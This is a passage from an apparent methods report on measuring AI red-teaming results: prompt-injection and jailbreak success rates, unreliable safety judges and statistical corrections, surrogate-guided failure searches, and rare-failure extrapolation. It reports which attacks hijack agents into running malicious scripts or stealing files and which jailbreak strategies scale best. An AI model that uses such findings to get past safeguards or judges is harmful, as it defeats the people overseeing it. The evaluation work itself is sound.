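and the ASR after 25 attempts would be practically 100%. Instead, about a fifth of the attacks never worked. An attack that fails to hijack the agent 25 times in a row probably has a p below about 11%. If p was close to zero for that fifth, it must have averaged about 71% for the rest to give 57% overall.

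The 57% was an average over attacks with very different success rates. Some of the difference came from the malicious task. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script worked often, while stealing files worked much less often. The user's request may also have mattered, because the same malicious task can be easier to carry out during one request than another. Five malicious tasks are too few to show how common the harder ones are.

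CAISI found an even larger effect from changing the attack. Its staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks using a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace, then tested them on user tasks they had set aside. On those tasks, the strongest existing attack had an ASR of 11%, and the strongest new one had 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which simulate banking, travel booking and Slack.

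Picking the strongest of several attacks exaggerates its measured success, but this bias, called the winner's curse, can't plausibly explain a gap of 70 points. The held-out tasks also rule out that the attacks worked only on the requests used to develop them. Even a very precise measurement of the old attack would have badly understated the risk from a determined attacker. More recent data from CAISI come from a public competition in which people kept inventing new attacks and made over 250,000 attempts on 13 models.

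### Fifty runs of each attack

Repeated runs can also show which attacks are reliable. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring an ASR for each attack, which estimates its p. The work comes mainly from Fuel iX, part of the technology company TELUS Digital. The researchers had GPT-4o write 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times against a simulated application, for 19,200 trials. GPT-4o was also the target and the judge, with a temperature of 1 in all three roles.

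Most of the attacks rarely or never worked, while a smaller group worked much more often. A single try on each attack would have given about the same average success rate but couldn't have separated the two groups.

The researchers used the estimates to improve the attack generator. They found pairs of attacks with similar wording but very different success rates, and had a language model use the contrasts to write an addition to the generator's instructions. The improved generator produced more attacks with high success rates than one whose addition came from pairs in which one attack had worked and the other had failed when each was tried once.

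A likely reason is that many single-try pairs contrast attacks that are equally good. If two attacks both have p = 0.3, one try of each will give one success and one failure 42% of the time. After 50 runs of each, the chance that their measured success rates differ by at least 30 points is below 0.2%. But 50 runs need 50 times as many rollouts as one. The comparison shows that better estimates help the optimiser. It doesn't show that running 384 attacks 50 times each is a better use of 19,200 rollouts than running 19,200 attacks once.

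Freenor and colleagues chose 384 attacks because trying that many independent attacks once each would measure the generator's average ASR to within five points. They chose 50 repetitions mainly to limit computation, and report that further repetitions barely changed the estimates. This is weak evidence of precision, because the 51st run can't move an average by more than two points, even if the average is ten points off. For an attack with p near one half, the 95% margin of error after 50 runs is about 14 points. An attack that never works in 50 runs could have a p of almost 6%, so the group near zero may include attacks that occasionally work as well as attacks that never do.

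### Judges that change their minds

The coding experiment used unit tests to score outcomes, but red teams that test for harmful text usually use a language model as the judge. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of clean rollouts, independently each time, there is a 63% chance that it will flag at least one in a set of 100 clean rollouts.

Some judge errors are random. Monteuuis and colleagues tested this with four attacks, five open-weight target models and two judges from Meta's Llama Guard family. They compared the usual single verdict with their stricter criterion, which here required ten harmful verdicts in a row. The stricter criterion lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 points in all 11 combinations they tested. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so the judge's randomness had caused it.

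Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the attack success rate by 15 to 54 percentage points. The largest fall, from 86% to 32%, was for Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, under the ten-verdict rule. The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because a judge that correctly labels a harmful answer 90% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time. But a judge at temperature 0 can make the same mistake every time.

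Some of these comparisons use only ten prompts, so a single prompt can change a rate by ten percentage points. The three attacks ranked in the same order under both rules, which suggests that judge randomness distorts absolute rates more than rankings. Requiring ten harmful verdicts before accepting an attack during the search raised the share of attacks that later passed the ten-verdict test by 12 to 30 percentage points.

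### Judges that disagree with people

Systematic errors are harder to deal with, because repeating the judgement doesn't reveal them. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) had two judges score the same 12 million answers given under attack by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of the answers as unsafe and HarmBench's classifier flagged 0.3%, a nearly 15-fold difference that came entirely from the judges.

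Biroli then labelled 500 answers by hand from another run of four million, leaving out 37 unclear ones. The last column below scales the results up to the whole run:

| Verdict | Answers | Harmful, of those checked | Implied harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges flagged | 5,092 | 84 of 96 | 4,500 |
| Only Granite, 20 hardest prompts | 2,893 | 2 of 97 | 60 |
| Only Granite, other prompts | 166,159 | 11 of 90 | 20,300 |
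| Only HarmBench | 6,118 | 61 of 84 | 4,400 |
| Neither | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 | 119,400 |

Only 14% of Granite's flags were right, compared with 79% of HarmBench's, but Granite caught 85% of the harmful answers that at least one judge flagged, compared with HarmBench's 30%. The bottom row matters most for the overall rate because it covers nearly all the answers. Three of the 96 answers checked in that row were harmful, so the judges may have missed about four times as many harmful answers as they found. The implied true rate is about 3.7%, close to Granite's 4.4% because Granite's false alarms and misses happened to nearly cancel out. The estimate is very uncertain, since the interval for the bottom row alone gives a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 9%.

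The errors also varied by prompt. On the 20 prompts where the attack worked least, Granite flagged about 1.4% of answers, and those flags were almost always wrong. A search that made up to 100 attempts on one of these prompts and stopped at the first flag would report a failure about three times in four. A search for the most frequently flagged prompts can therefore select prompts that the judge misgrades, and rerunning them with the same judge will repeat the mistake.

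In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) compared judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on answers from four models under five kinds of attack. In a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance on average. HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to unmodified harmful requests.

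The judges were right only half the time on answers that another automatic judge had already flagged, which were the only ones people labelled. That sample left out most of the obvious refusals, which any judge would get right. But the flagged answers are the ones that go into a red team's report. Adding more judges wouldn't necessarily help, because the judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously.

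False alarms inflate the measured attack success rate (ASR) most for attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N jailbreaking, which could make up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest ASR in one comparison, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flags that were correct. This adjustment can overcorrect when a request has several flagged answers. If each of ten flags has an independent 20% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 89%. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers per request rather than stopping at the first.

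*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over several messages, reports that two recently released judges still gave attack success rates about 30% apart for two of its target models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

If a judge's error rates are known, the measured ASR can be corrected. As before, let t be the share of real failures the judge catches and f the share of clean rollouts it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is r = t·p + f·(1 − p), and solving for p gives

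p = (r − f)/(t − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). For the two agents near the start of this report, it changes the measured rates of 0.46 and 0.60 to 0.5, which removes the false difference between them.

In practice, the tester has to estimate t and f from rollouts that people have labelled, and the uncertainty in those estimates carries over. If people label m₁ real failures and m₀ clean rollouts, and the judge scores n others, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

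[r(1 − r)/n + p² · t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − p)² · f(1 − f)/m₀]/(t − f)².

Increasing n shrinks only the first term. When failures are rare, the last term dominates, because nearly all the rollouts are clean and a small error in f affects them all. Suppose p = 0.02, t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, so the judge flags 6.7% of rollouts. With 100 labelled failures and 100 labelled clean rollouts, the corrected rate has a standard error of at least about 2.5 points, however many rollouts are judged. That is larger than the true rate of 2%. Reducing it to half a point would take about 2,500 labelled clean rollouts.

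Lee and colleagues suggest using a small pilot to decide how to divide the labelling between failures and clean rollouts. In this example, nearly all of it should go to clean rollouts.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds the same uncertainty into a test of whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit. One of its comparisons uses a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts. If the true failure rate is 15% and the judge is right 90% of the time on both failures and clean rollouts, the test would certify the system about 80% of the time, roughly as often as a test that used only the human labels. The judge's verdicts add little because its error rates are so uncertain. If those rates were known exactly, the 10,000 verdicts would be enough to certify the system almost every time.

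The correction also becomes unstable when t − f is small, because it divides by that difference. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured t − f for judges marking answers to biology questions. For one judge, the difference was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B, and the interval around 0.09 included zero. Dividing by 0.09 turns a one-point error in the measured rate into an error of about 11 points in the corrected rate.

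Estimating the error rates on one model and reusing them for another saves labelling but can distort comparisons. In the case study that included these biology questions, Fiedler found that it could make the better model appear worse with high confidence. For the two equally unsafe agents above, using the first agent's error rates (t = 0.76 and f = 0.16) for both would give corrected rates of 50% and 73%, a wider gap than in the raw figures.

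For rare failures, having people check a random sample of the flagged rollouts is usually more efficient. In the example with p = 0.02, about 27% of flags are correct. If the judge has scored 10,000 rollouts, checking 200 of the flags would measure the share of rollouts that are correctly flagged failures with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. This avoids estimating f, but it doesn't measure the failures the judge missed. Estimating those requires people to label unflagged rollouts too, usually far more than the 96 in Biroli's audit. If 3% of 1,000 unflagged answers were harmful, the interval would be roughly 2% to 4%, instead of the audit's 1% to 9%.

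## Experiments with surrogate models that predict failures

Running the same input dozens of times is practical when a rollout costs a few cents. But a simulated robot task can take minutes, and a real one also needs someone to reset the scene. In these cases, testers often use a *surrogate model*, which predicts the outcome of a rollout without running the agent, and save rollouts for the inputs with the worst predicted outcomes.

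### The loop

Most surrogate-guided searches follow the same steps:

1. Run the agent on some random inputs and record the failures.
2. Fit a model that predicts the failure probability p of any input from its features.
3. Use the model to score thousands of untested inputs.
4. Run the agent on the inputs with the highest scores.
5. Add the results to the data, refit the model and return to step 3.

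The formula for the score in step 3 is the *acquisition rule*. *Bayesian optimisation* is a version of this loop in which the model also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. The model is usually a *Gaussian process*, which gives each input u a hidden score f(u). Before any data is collected, the scores of any set of inputs are assumed to follow a joint normal distribution, with higher correlations between the scores of more similar inputs. Two emails might count as similar if their sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) are close together.

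The hidden score can be any number, so the model converts it to a probability:

p(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−f(u))).

An input with x failures in k rollouts then contributes

p(u)^x · (1 − p(u))^(k − x)

to the likelihood. This is the binomial formula without its constant, and it works for one rollout as well as for four. Suppose that before testing, f has a mean of −2.2 for every email (p = 0.1) and a standard deviation of 1.5, and that the scores of two similarly worded emails have a correlation of 0.8. The tester runs only email A. The most likely scores then give these probabilities:

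| Record of email A | p for email A | p for email B (never run) |
|---|---|---|
| No rollouts | 10% | 10% |
| 0 failures in 1 | 8% | 9% |
| 0 failures in 4 | 6% | 7% |
| 1 failure in 1 | 33% | 27% |
| 3 failures in 4 | 50% | 39% |
| 4 failures in 4 | 67% | 54% |

An ordinary regression on observed failure rates would treat one failure in one rollout the same as four in four, although the second is much stronger evidence. Labelling an email "dangerous" if any of its four rollouts fails is also a mistake. If each rollout fails with probability p, the model would then learn the probability of at least one failure in four, 1 − (1 − p)^4, which is 34% when p = 0.1. A search like Zhao and colleagues' scores four failures in four as zero, so its surrogate should learn from the original counts, because one trained on the scores would predict that the hardest scenes are easy.

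A neural-network classifier can use the same likelihood. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is

−[x · ln p + (k − x) · ln(1 − p)],

which is minus the logarithm of the formula above. The tester only has to enter four rollouts as four separate records.

The simplest acquisition rule picks the inputs with the highest predicted p. The upper-confidence-bound rule from bandit methods picks the inputs with the highest μ(u) + β · s(u), where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of f(u) given the data, and β sets the weight given to uncertainty. The relevant uncertainty is about p, not the next outcome. After 500 rollouts of an email with p = 0.5, the next outcome is still unpredictable, but the tester would learn almost nothing about p from another run.

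Another common rule, *expected improvement*, scores an input by how much it should beat the best result so far, on average. With yes-or-no outcomes, "best so far" should be the highest fitted value. If it is the highest observed failure rate, one failure in one rollout sets it to 100%, and no later input can improve on it.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A good agent may fail too rarely to provide enough data for training a failure predictor. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied a simulated humanoid that typically fell once in 110,000 episodes. Training took about 300,000 episodes, and testing it for that many would produce only around three falls. They therefore trained a neural network on the logs from the agent's training, when it was weaker and fell more often. The network predicts failure from the starting position and the stage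 of training. To find a failure in the finished agent, the search draws a batch of random starting positions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats until the agent fails.

Finding a failure with the predictor took 33 episodes for the median of five humanoid agents, compared with 110,000 for random testing. For agents driving a simulated car, it took 5 instead of 1,000. The expected search time for the humanoid fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Rerunning the starting positions that had caused failures in training took about 10,000 episodes, and for one agent it found no failures.

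The predictor only has to rank starting positions correctly by p. If it overestimates every p tenfold, the search still picks the same positions. But the weaker agents must fail in ways similar to the finished one, and a kind of failure that first appeared late in training would be missing from most of the logs.

These results also show that a surrogate can be useful even if it is inaccurate. With an average of 33 episodes per failure, the chosen positions led to a fall only about 3% of the time, but that is still about 3,300 times the rate of 1 in 110,000.

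### Choosing prompts for a chatbot

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, applied the loop to language models. In their main experiments, the target was the chatbot BlenderBot-3B, and a classifier scored how offensive each answer was. A Gaussian process predicted that score from the prompt's sentence embedding, and the search chose prompts by expected improvement, with a penalty for prompts that resembled earlier successes. One version only picked prompts from a fixed pool, while another also replaced words in them. Each search had 20,000 queries. The table shows the share of queries that drew an offensive answer:

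| Source of prompts | Random | Most offensive prompts first | Gaussian process | Gaussian process with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model Bloom | 0.8% | 7.8% | 10.3% | 39.1% |
| Written by the model OPT-66B | 4.2% | 41.5% | 11.4% | 70.8% |
| ConvAI2 dialogues | 1.1% | 4.8% | 4.3% | 44.0% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 41.3% |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 25.2% | 57.2% | 50.2% | 65.2% |

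The Gaussian process beat random choice on all five pools, but on three of them it did worse than the much simpler method of ranking prompts by how offensive the prompts themselves are. Adding that offensiveness score to the Gaussian process's inputs produced a method that matched or beat both on every pool. A red team should therefore try any simple predictor it already has before building an elaborate one.

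The winner's curse doesn't inflate these percentages, because the search chose each prompt before the chatbot answered it. It does affect the list of successful prompts. Lee and colleagues queried each prompt once and modelled the chatbot as if it always gave the same answer, so readers can't tell from the list which prompts would work again. The search also looks for prompts whose answers the classifier flags, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some of those answers may be harmless.

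### Searching a simulator of the simulator

*Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) uses a surrogate to guide a quality-diversity search. The search looks for arrangements of objects, and in one task also human movements, that make a robot arm and a person work together slowly. The surrogate first predicts where the person and the robot will move, then uses those paths to predict how long the task will take. An inner loop searches for scenarios that the surrogate predicts will be slow and different from one another. An outer loop simulates those scenarios, stores the results in the archive and retrains the surrogate on them.

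After 10,000 simulations, the surrogate methods had produced significantly better archives than MAP-Elites in two of three experiments, and the third showed no significant difference. In one task, MAP-Elites found no failures when the person moved almost perfectly and the two goals were far apart, but the surrogate methods did. The surrogate methods saved computing time only in the collaboration tasks, where a simulation lasts a couple of minutes. The researchers also recreated four scenarios with a real robot arm and a person who copied the simulated movements. This shows that such failures can happen outside the simulator, but not how often people would move that way.

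*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer kind of surrogate that predicts the whole episode. This surrogate is a *world model*, which predicts what the agent will do next and how its surroundings will change. Given a starting configuration, the model generates several imagined episodes, estimates when each would end and whether it would end in failure, and averages the results. The model learns from the agent's training logs, so it needs no extra simulations.

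DreamTest was tested on a parking car, a balancing humanoid and a car that drives by camera. Each search could run 50 configurations in the real simulator, and only failures missing from the training log counted. The best DreamTest searches found an average of 14.5 new failures for parking (compared with 11.2 for the best rival surrogates), 21.5 for the humanoid (compared with 17.6) and 12.2 for driving (compared with 6.8). The humanoid difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Random testing found fewer than one new failure for each car and at most four for the humanoid.

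Imagining the episode helped most with driving, where the outcome depends on how the car handles the whole road. It made no significant difference for the humanoid, probably because the starting posture largely determines whether it falls.

Xu and colleagues also reran most of the logged configurations with the finished agents. Only 2% to 10% of the pass-or-fail labels changed, but failures were rare. By my count from the published totals, about 60% of the recorded failures in the parking and humanoid tasks passed on the rerun, as did about 38% in the driving task.

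The agents had improved since the early logs, but improvement can't fully explain the changed outcomes. For the humanoid, nearly as many passes turned into failures (406) as failures into passes (439), which suggests that much of the change was chance. A single rollout was still informative. When retested, the humanoid fell about 41% of the time in configurations with a recorded failure, compared with 4% in those with a recorded pass.

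Each of the 50 submitted configurations ran only once in the simulator, so some of the new failures may occur rarely. Running each new failure 20 more times would take about 240 to 430 simulations per search.

### Predicting what a real robot will do

Two Google DeepMind projects use surrogates in place of physical robots. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) starts with photographs from a robot's cameras and uses an image generator to change the lighting, the table or the objects nearby. It then measures how far each edited image is from ordinary ones in the robot controller's internal representation. The predicted failure rate for a condition is the share of its images beyond a set distance, chosen so that the prediction is right for ordinary scenes.

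They checked the predictions for two controllers under 12 conditions, with at least 20 real trials of each controller per condition. One correct prediction was that raising or lowering the table would reduce success much more than having a person stand nearby. Changing the height cut one controller's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while the person made little difference.

The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one controller and 19 for the other. Majumdar and colleagues describe 19 points as roughly within the noise of 20 trials. That is fair for a single condition but not for an average over 12, because with 20 trials, perfect predictions would miss the observed rates by at most about 9 points on average. The first controller's predictions were therefore about as good as this experiment could detect, while the second's had errors beyond sampling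 noise.

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) use a video generator as the world model in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. The controller receives a generated scene and chooses its next movements. The generator then produces video of the result from four camera views, and the controller responds to that video. People then judge whether the eight-second episode succeeded.

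Across more than 1,600 real trials, the video model accurately ranked eight versions of a controller on ordinary tasks but underestimated their success rates. It also sometimes generates objects from nowhere, which could produce a failure that wouldn't happen in reality or hide one that would.

For red-teaming, the researchers generated scenes with hazards. In one, the robot reached for a red block and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still on it. Both failures happened again when the researchers rebuilt the scenes with real props, but this doesn't show what share of the predicted failures would recur.

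### False discoveries and untested regions

A search that picks the highest predictions tends to pick the surrogate's overestimates, and generating more imagined episodes doesn't remove them. In the DreamTest humanoid and driving searches with the best results, the 50 chosen configurations came from a fresh pool, so few could have repeated known failures. So more than half of the humanoid picks and three quarters of the driving picks probably passed.

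A surrogate can also do well on past data and fail in use. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) describes a simulation of 17 language-model agents over 100 steps, which takes 1,700 model calls. The researchers fitted a surrogate to replace those calls, but it wrongly predicted that the language model would stay put in group situations where the model acted. They revised the surrogate, froze it and compared it with 44 new runs. Red teams that replace a language model with a surrogate also need to check it against new runs.

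A surrogate's underestimates are harder to find than its overestimates. In the earlier screening example, 50 of 1,000 emails are dangerous. If a surrogate flags 80% of the dangerous emails and 10% of the others, it flags 40 dangerous emails and 95 safe ones. Confirming all 135 with real rollouts removes nearly all the false discoveries, but the other ten dangerous emails never get a rollout. Refitting the surrogate corrects its overestimates because the search keeps testing them, but the underestimates may persist because the search collects no data that would contradict them.

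Starting from known failures can also limit how many new ones a search finds. When Xu and colleagues combined DreamTest with a genetic algorithm that starts from recorded failures, it found an average of 36.8 driving failures, of which 33 were exact repeats. Some less accurate surrogates found more new failures with the same algorithm, possibly because their errors led the search elsewhere.

The usual safeguard is to use part of the budget on random inputs. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside their method when estimating risk, which at most doubles the amount of testing. But random rollouts are a slow way to find individual missed emails. If the tester runs 100 of the 865 unflagged emails once each, there is only a 45% chance that the agent will fail on any of the ten dangerous ones. The random sample is more useful for measuring the average failure rate.

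Some errors come from missing information. Majumdar and colleagues' method relies on images, so it can't detect that an object has become heavier if it looks the same. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, but real trials with heavier objects would.

### Correcting the average with a small real sample

*Prediction-powered inference* combines a surrogate's predictions for many inputs with real rollouts on a few. Zhou and colleagues, who use it in their tests of language-model updates, credit it to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. If the surrogate predicts g(u) for each of N inputs, and the tester runs a random n of them once each, with outcomes y of 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated average failure rate is

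(average of g over all N inputs) + (average of y − g over the n tested inputs).

The second term estimates the surrogate's average error and removes it. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the surrogate is poor.

Take the earlier population in which 10% of emails have p = 0.55 and the rest have p = 0.05, so the true average is 10%. Suppose there are 10,000 emails, and the surrogate identifies the two groups correctly but predicts only 0.40 and 0.02. Its average prediction is

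0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 5.8%.

The tester runs 500 random emails once each. By chance, 60 are from the dangerous group instead of the expected 50. Of those, 33 fail, as do 22 of the other 440, so the observed failure rate is 55/500, or 11.0%. The surrogate's average prediction for the same 500 emails is

(60 × 0.40 + 440 × 0.02)/500 = 6.56%.

The correction is 11.0 − 6.56 = 4.44 percentage points, and the final estimate is 5.8 + 4.44 = 10.24%. This estimate is closer to the truth than either the surrogate or the real sample alone, because the surrogate shows that the sample contained too many dangerous emails.

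The standard error is the standard deviation of y − g divided by √n, which is 1.2 points here. The 95% interval runs from about 7.9% to 12.6%. Without the surrogate, the standard error would be 1.4 points.

On average, this surrogate reduces the number of real rollouts needed for a given precision by about 24%, which is a modest gain. Even a surrogate that predicted every p exactly would save only 25%, because it still couldn't predict the randomness of each rollout. With one rollout per input, the largest possible saving equals the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0.25 in this population. The possible saving is larger for agents that behave more consistently on each input.

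The correction requires a random sample that the surrogate wasn't trained on, because its errors on outcomes it has already fitted will look too small. Inputs that the search chose also need inverse-probability weights to account for the adaptive sampling. Hsu and Shekhar use such weights for language-model tests and find that their intervals narrow more slowly when predictions are poor or selection is very uneven.

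The video model predicts success rates that are too low, an error this method can correct. Choromanski and colleagues compared 80 combinations of scene and instruction in the video model and in reality. The average difference between the predicted and real success rates could correct predictions for thousands of similar scenes, if the 80 were a random sample of them. It wouldn't correct predictions for scenes with new hazards, where the video model may make different errors.

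The method also cannot measure very rare failure rates. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 500 rollouts has a 95% chance of containing no failures. The corrected estimate is then the surrogate's average prediction for the whole population minus its average for the sample, which is close to zero whatever the surrogate predicted.

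## Estimates of failures too rare to observe directly

An agent that fails once in 100,000 rollouts will show no failures in most tests. A tester would need about 300,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing one, while a service that runs the agent a million times a day should expect ten failures daily. Several methods try to estimate such rare failure rates by combining a smaller sample with an assumption about behavior the sample doesn't capture. Because the assumption replaces missing data, the best evidence of a method's accuracy comes from experiments in which researchers also collected a much larger sample and compared the estimate with it.

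### From a hundred attempts to a thousand

ASR@N measures the risk from *Best-of-N sampling*, in which an attacker keeps trying until something works. Measuring ASR@1,000 directly takes 1,000 attempts on every harmful request. Feng and colleagues use a method called SABER to estimate it from about 100 attempts per request.

SABER assumes that p varies between requests according to a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

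p^(α − 1) · (1 − p)^(β − 1).

A request withstands N independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. Multiplying the density by this factor only changes the second exponent, from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the average over all requests has an exact form:

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N the second bracket is close to N^(−α), so the share of requests without a failure falls roughly as N to the power −α. The requests that last N attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/N, and α determines how many of those there are. A small α means many requests with p near zero, and therefore slow growth in ASR@N. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round.)

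With α = 0.4 and β = 4, ASR@1 is α/(α + β), or about 9%. The exact formula gives 73.6% for ASR@100 and 89.4% for ASR@1,000. Making ten times as many attempts divides the share of requests without a failure by about 10^0.4, or 2.5.

To use the formula, Feng and colleagues fit α and β to the number of failures on each request. They then start from the measured ASR@n and extrapolate with

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α.

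One attempt per request, the best plan for estimating an average, doesn't work here, because it reveals only the ratio α/(α + β). With about 800 attempts in total, the mean error was 3.0 percentage points for ten attempts on each of 80 requests. It was 3.4 points for five attempts on each of 159 requests, and 3.5 points for 20 on each of 40. (The paper's labels for these budgets are ten times too high.)

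For the main test, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests, with 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge. SABER's predictions of ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts per request were off by 1.66 points on average, according to the abstract and detailed results, although the introduction gives 1.25. Its largest error was 6 points, and nine of its 12 predictions were too low. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed failure rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N, was off by 12.04 points. It treats a request with no failures in 100 attempts as one that will never fail.

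The formula also explains why attacks can change places in a ranking. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a trained attack called ADV-LLM had a higher ASR@1 than random changes to the letters and capitals of a prompt. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and at 1,000 attempts their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. The fitted α was 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for the random changes. ADV-LLM worked quickly on some requests but almost never on many others, while the random changes left fewer requests with p near zero.

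### Requests that never fail

A beta distribution gives zero probability to p = 0, so SABER's predicted ASR always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. A real system may block a share π of requests every time, in which case ASR@N levels off at 1 − π. Feng and colleagues derive a version of the formula for this case, but a small sample can't show whether it applies. A request with p = 0.003 has a 74% chance of producing no failures in 100 attempts, which would make it look like one that is always blocked, but it has a 95% chance of producing at least one failure in 1,000 attempts. The same doubt applies to the one-fifth of attacks that never worked in CAISI's test, which tried each attack 25 times.

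In the example with α = 0.4, 26.4% of requests have no failures after 100 attempts. If none of them can fail, ASR@1,000 will still be 73.6%. The beta distribution instead implies that about 60% of them will fail by the thousandth attempt. This estimate is based on the requests with one or two failures, which show how common values of p around 0.01 or 0.02 are. The fitted curve extends that pattern to p = 0.001, where 100 attempts provide almost no information.

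The extension mostly worked in these experiments. The beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the 12 combinations, and the predictions were still reasonable in the other three. The longest extrapolation to 1,000 attempts started from 50 attempts and had a mean error of 2.3 points. The experiments didn't test a prediction for 100,000 attempts, which would depend far more on requests with p near zero.

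### From a thousand inputs to a hundred thousand

Wider use also brings new inputs, one of which may be much more dangerous than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how dangerous the worst of many future inputs will be.

Let p_n be the failure probability that only one input in n exceeds. With 1,000 test inputs, a tester can estimate p_100 and roughly estimate p_1,000, but p_100,000 lies outside the data. Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. They assume the shape called Gumbel, for which

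ln(share of inputs with a score above ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for ψ gives −(ln n + b)/a, and converting back to a probability gives

−ln p_n = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a).

(The paper's version has the wrong sign on b.) Each tenfold increase in n therefore shrinks −ln p_n by the same factor. Suppose p_100 is 10^(−6) and p_1,000 is 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast for p_10,000 is 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and the forecast for p_100,000 is 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%. So even if the worst input in a test fails only once in 10,000 rollouts, the forecast would include an input that fails about once in 60.

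The same line also gives the share of inputs whose failure probability is above any chosen p, and the chance of at least one failure if each of n inputs is run once.

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances and tested four versions of Claude, two of them without safety training. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About 34% of forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

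The method assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, so it does not cover an attacker who learns from failed attempts. It also depends on only ten data points, and a different set of test inputs would change them.

A less obvious limitation is that in most of the experiments, the researchers measured p as the probability that the model would write one particular harmful text. Calculating that takes a single pass through the model, however small the probability is, but it doesn't count other harmful answers. A tester using ordinary rollouts would observe a rate of zero on most inputs, and ψ isn't defined for zero. The forecast therefore needs accurate estimates of very small probabilities from some other method.

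### Making failures common and reweighting them

*Importance sampling* can provide those estimates. The tester runs an altered version of the agent that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. Let P(y) be the probability that the original agent produces the rollout y, let Q(y) be the same for the altered version, and let h(y) be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

p = Σ P(y) · h(y) = Σ Q(y) · [P(y)/Q(y)] · h(y).

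The second sum is an average over the altered version's rollouts, in which each failure has the weight P(y)/Q(y). With k rollouts of the altered version, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/k) · Σ [P(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ)] · h(yᵢ).

This is right on average as long as the altered version can produce every failure that the original can.

Suppose the original agent fails with probability p = 0.0001, and the altered version makes every failing rollout 5,000 times as likely, so it fails half the time. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0002. In 100 rollouts the tester should see about 50 failures, so the estimate of p is about 50 × 0.0002/100 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 10% of p. Direct sampling would need about a million rollouts for the same precision.

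The method works much less well if the alteration makes only some failures more likely. Suppose the original agent fails in two ways, A and B, each with a probability of 0.00005 per rollout. The altered version produces A half the time but B only once in 100,000 rollouts, so each A failure has a weight of 0.0001 and each B failure has a weight of 5. The estimate is still right on average, but in 1,000 rollouts there is a 99% chance that B never appears. The estimate is then about 0.00005, half the true value, with a small and misleading error bar. In the remaining 1% of cases, a single B failure adds 5/1,000 to the estimate, which makes it about 50 times the true value.

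Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. If the altered version fails with probability r, the variance is

(p²/k) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

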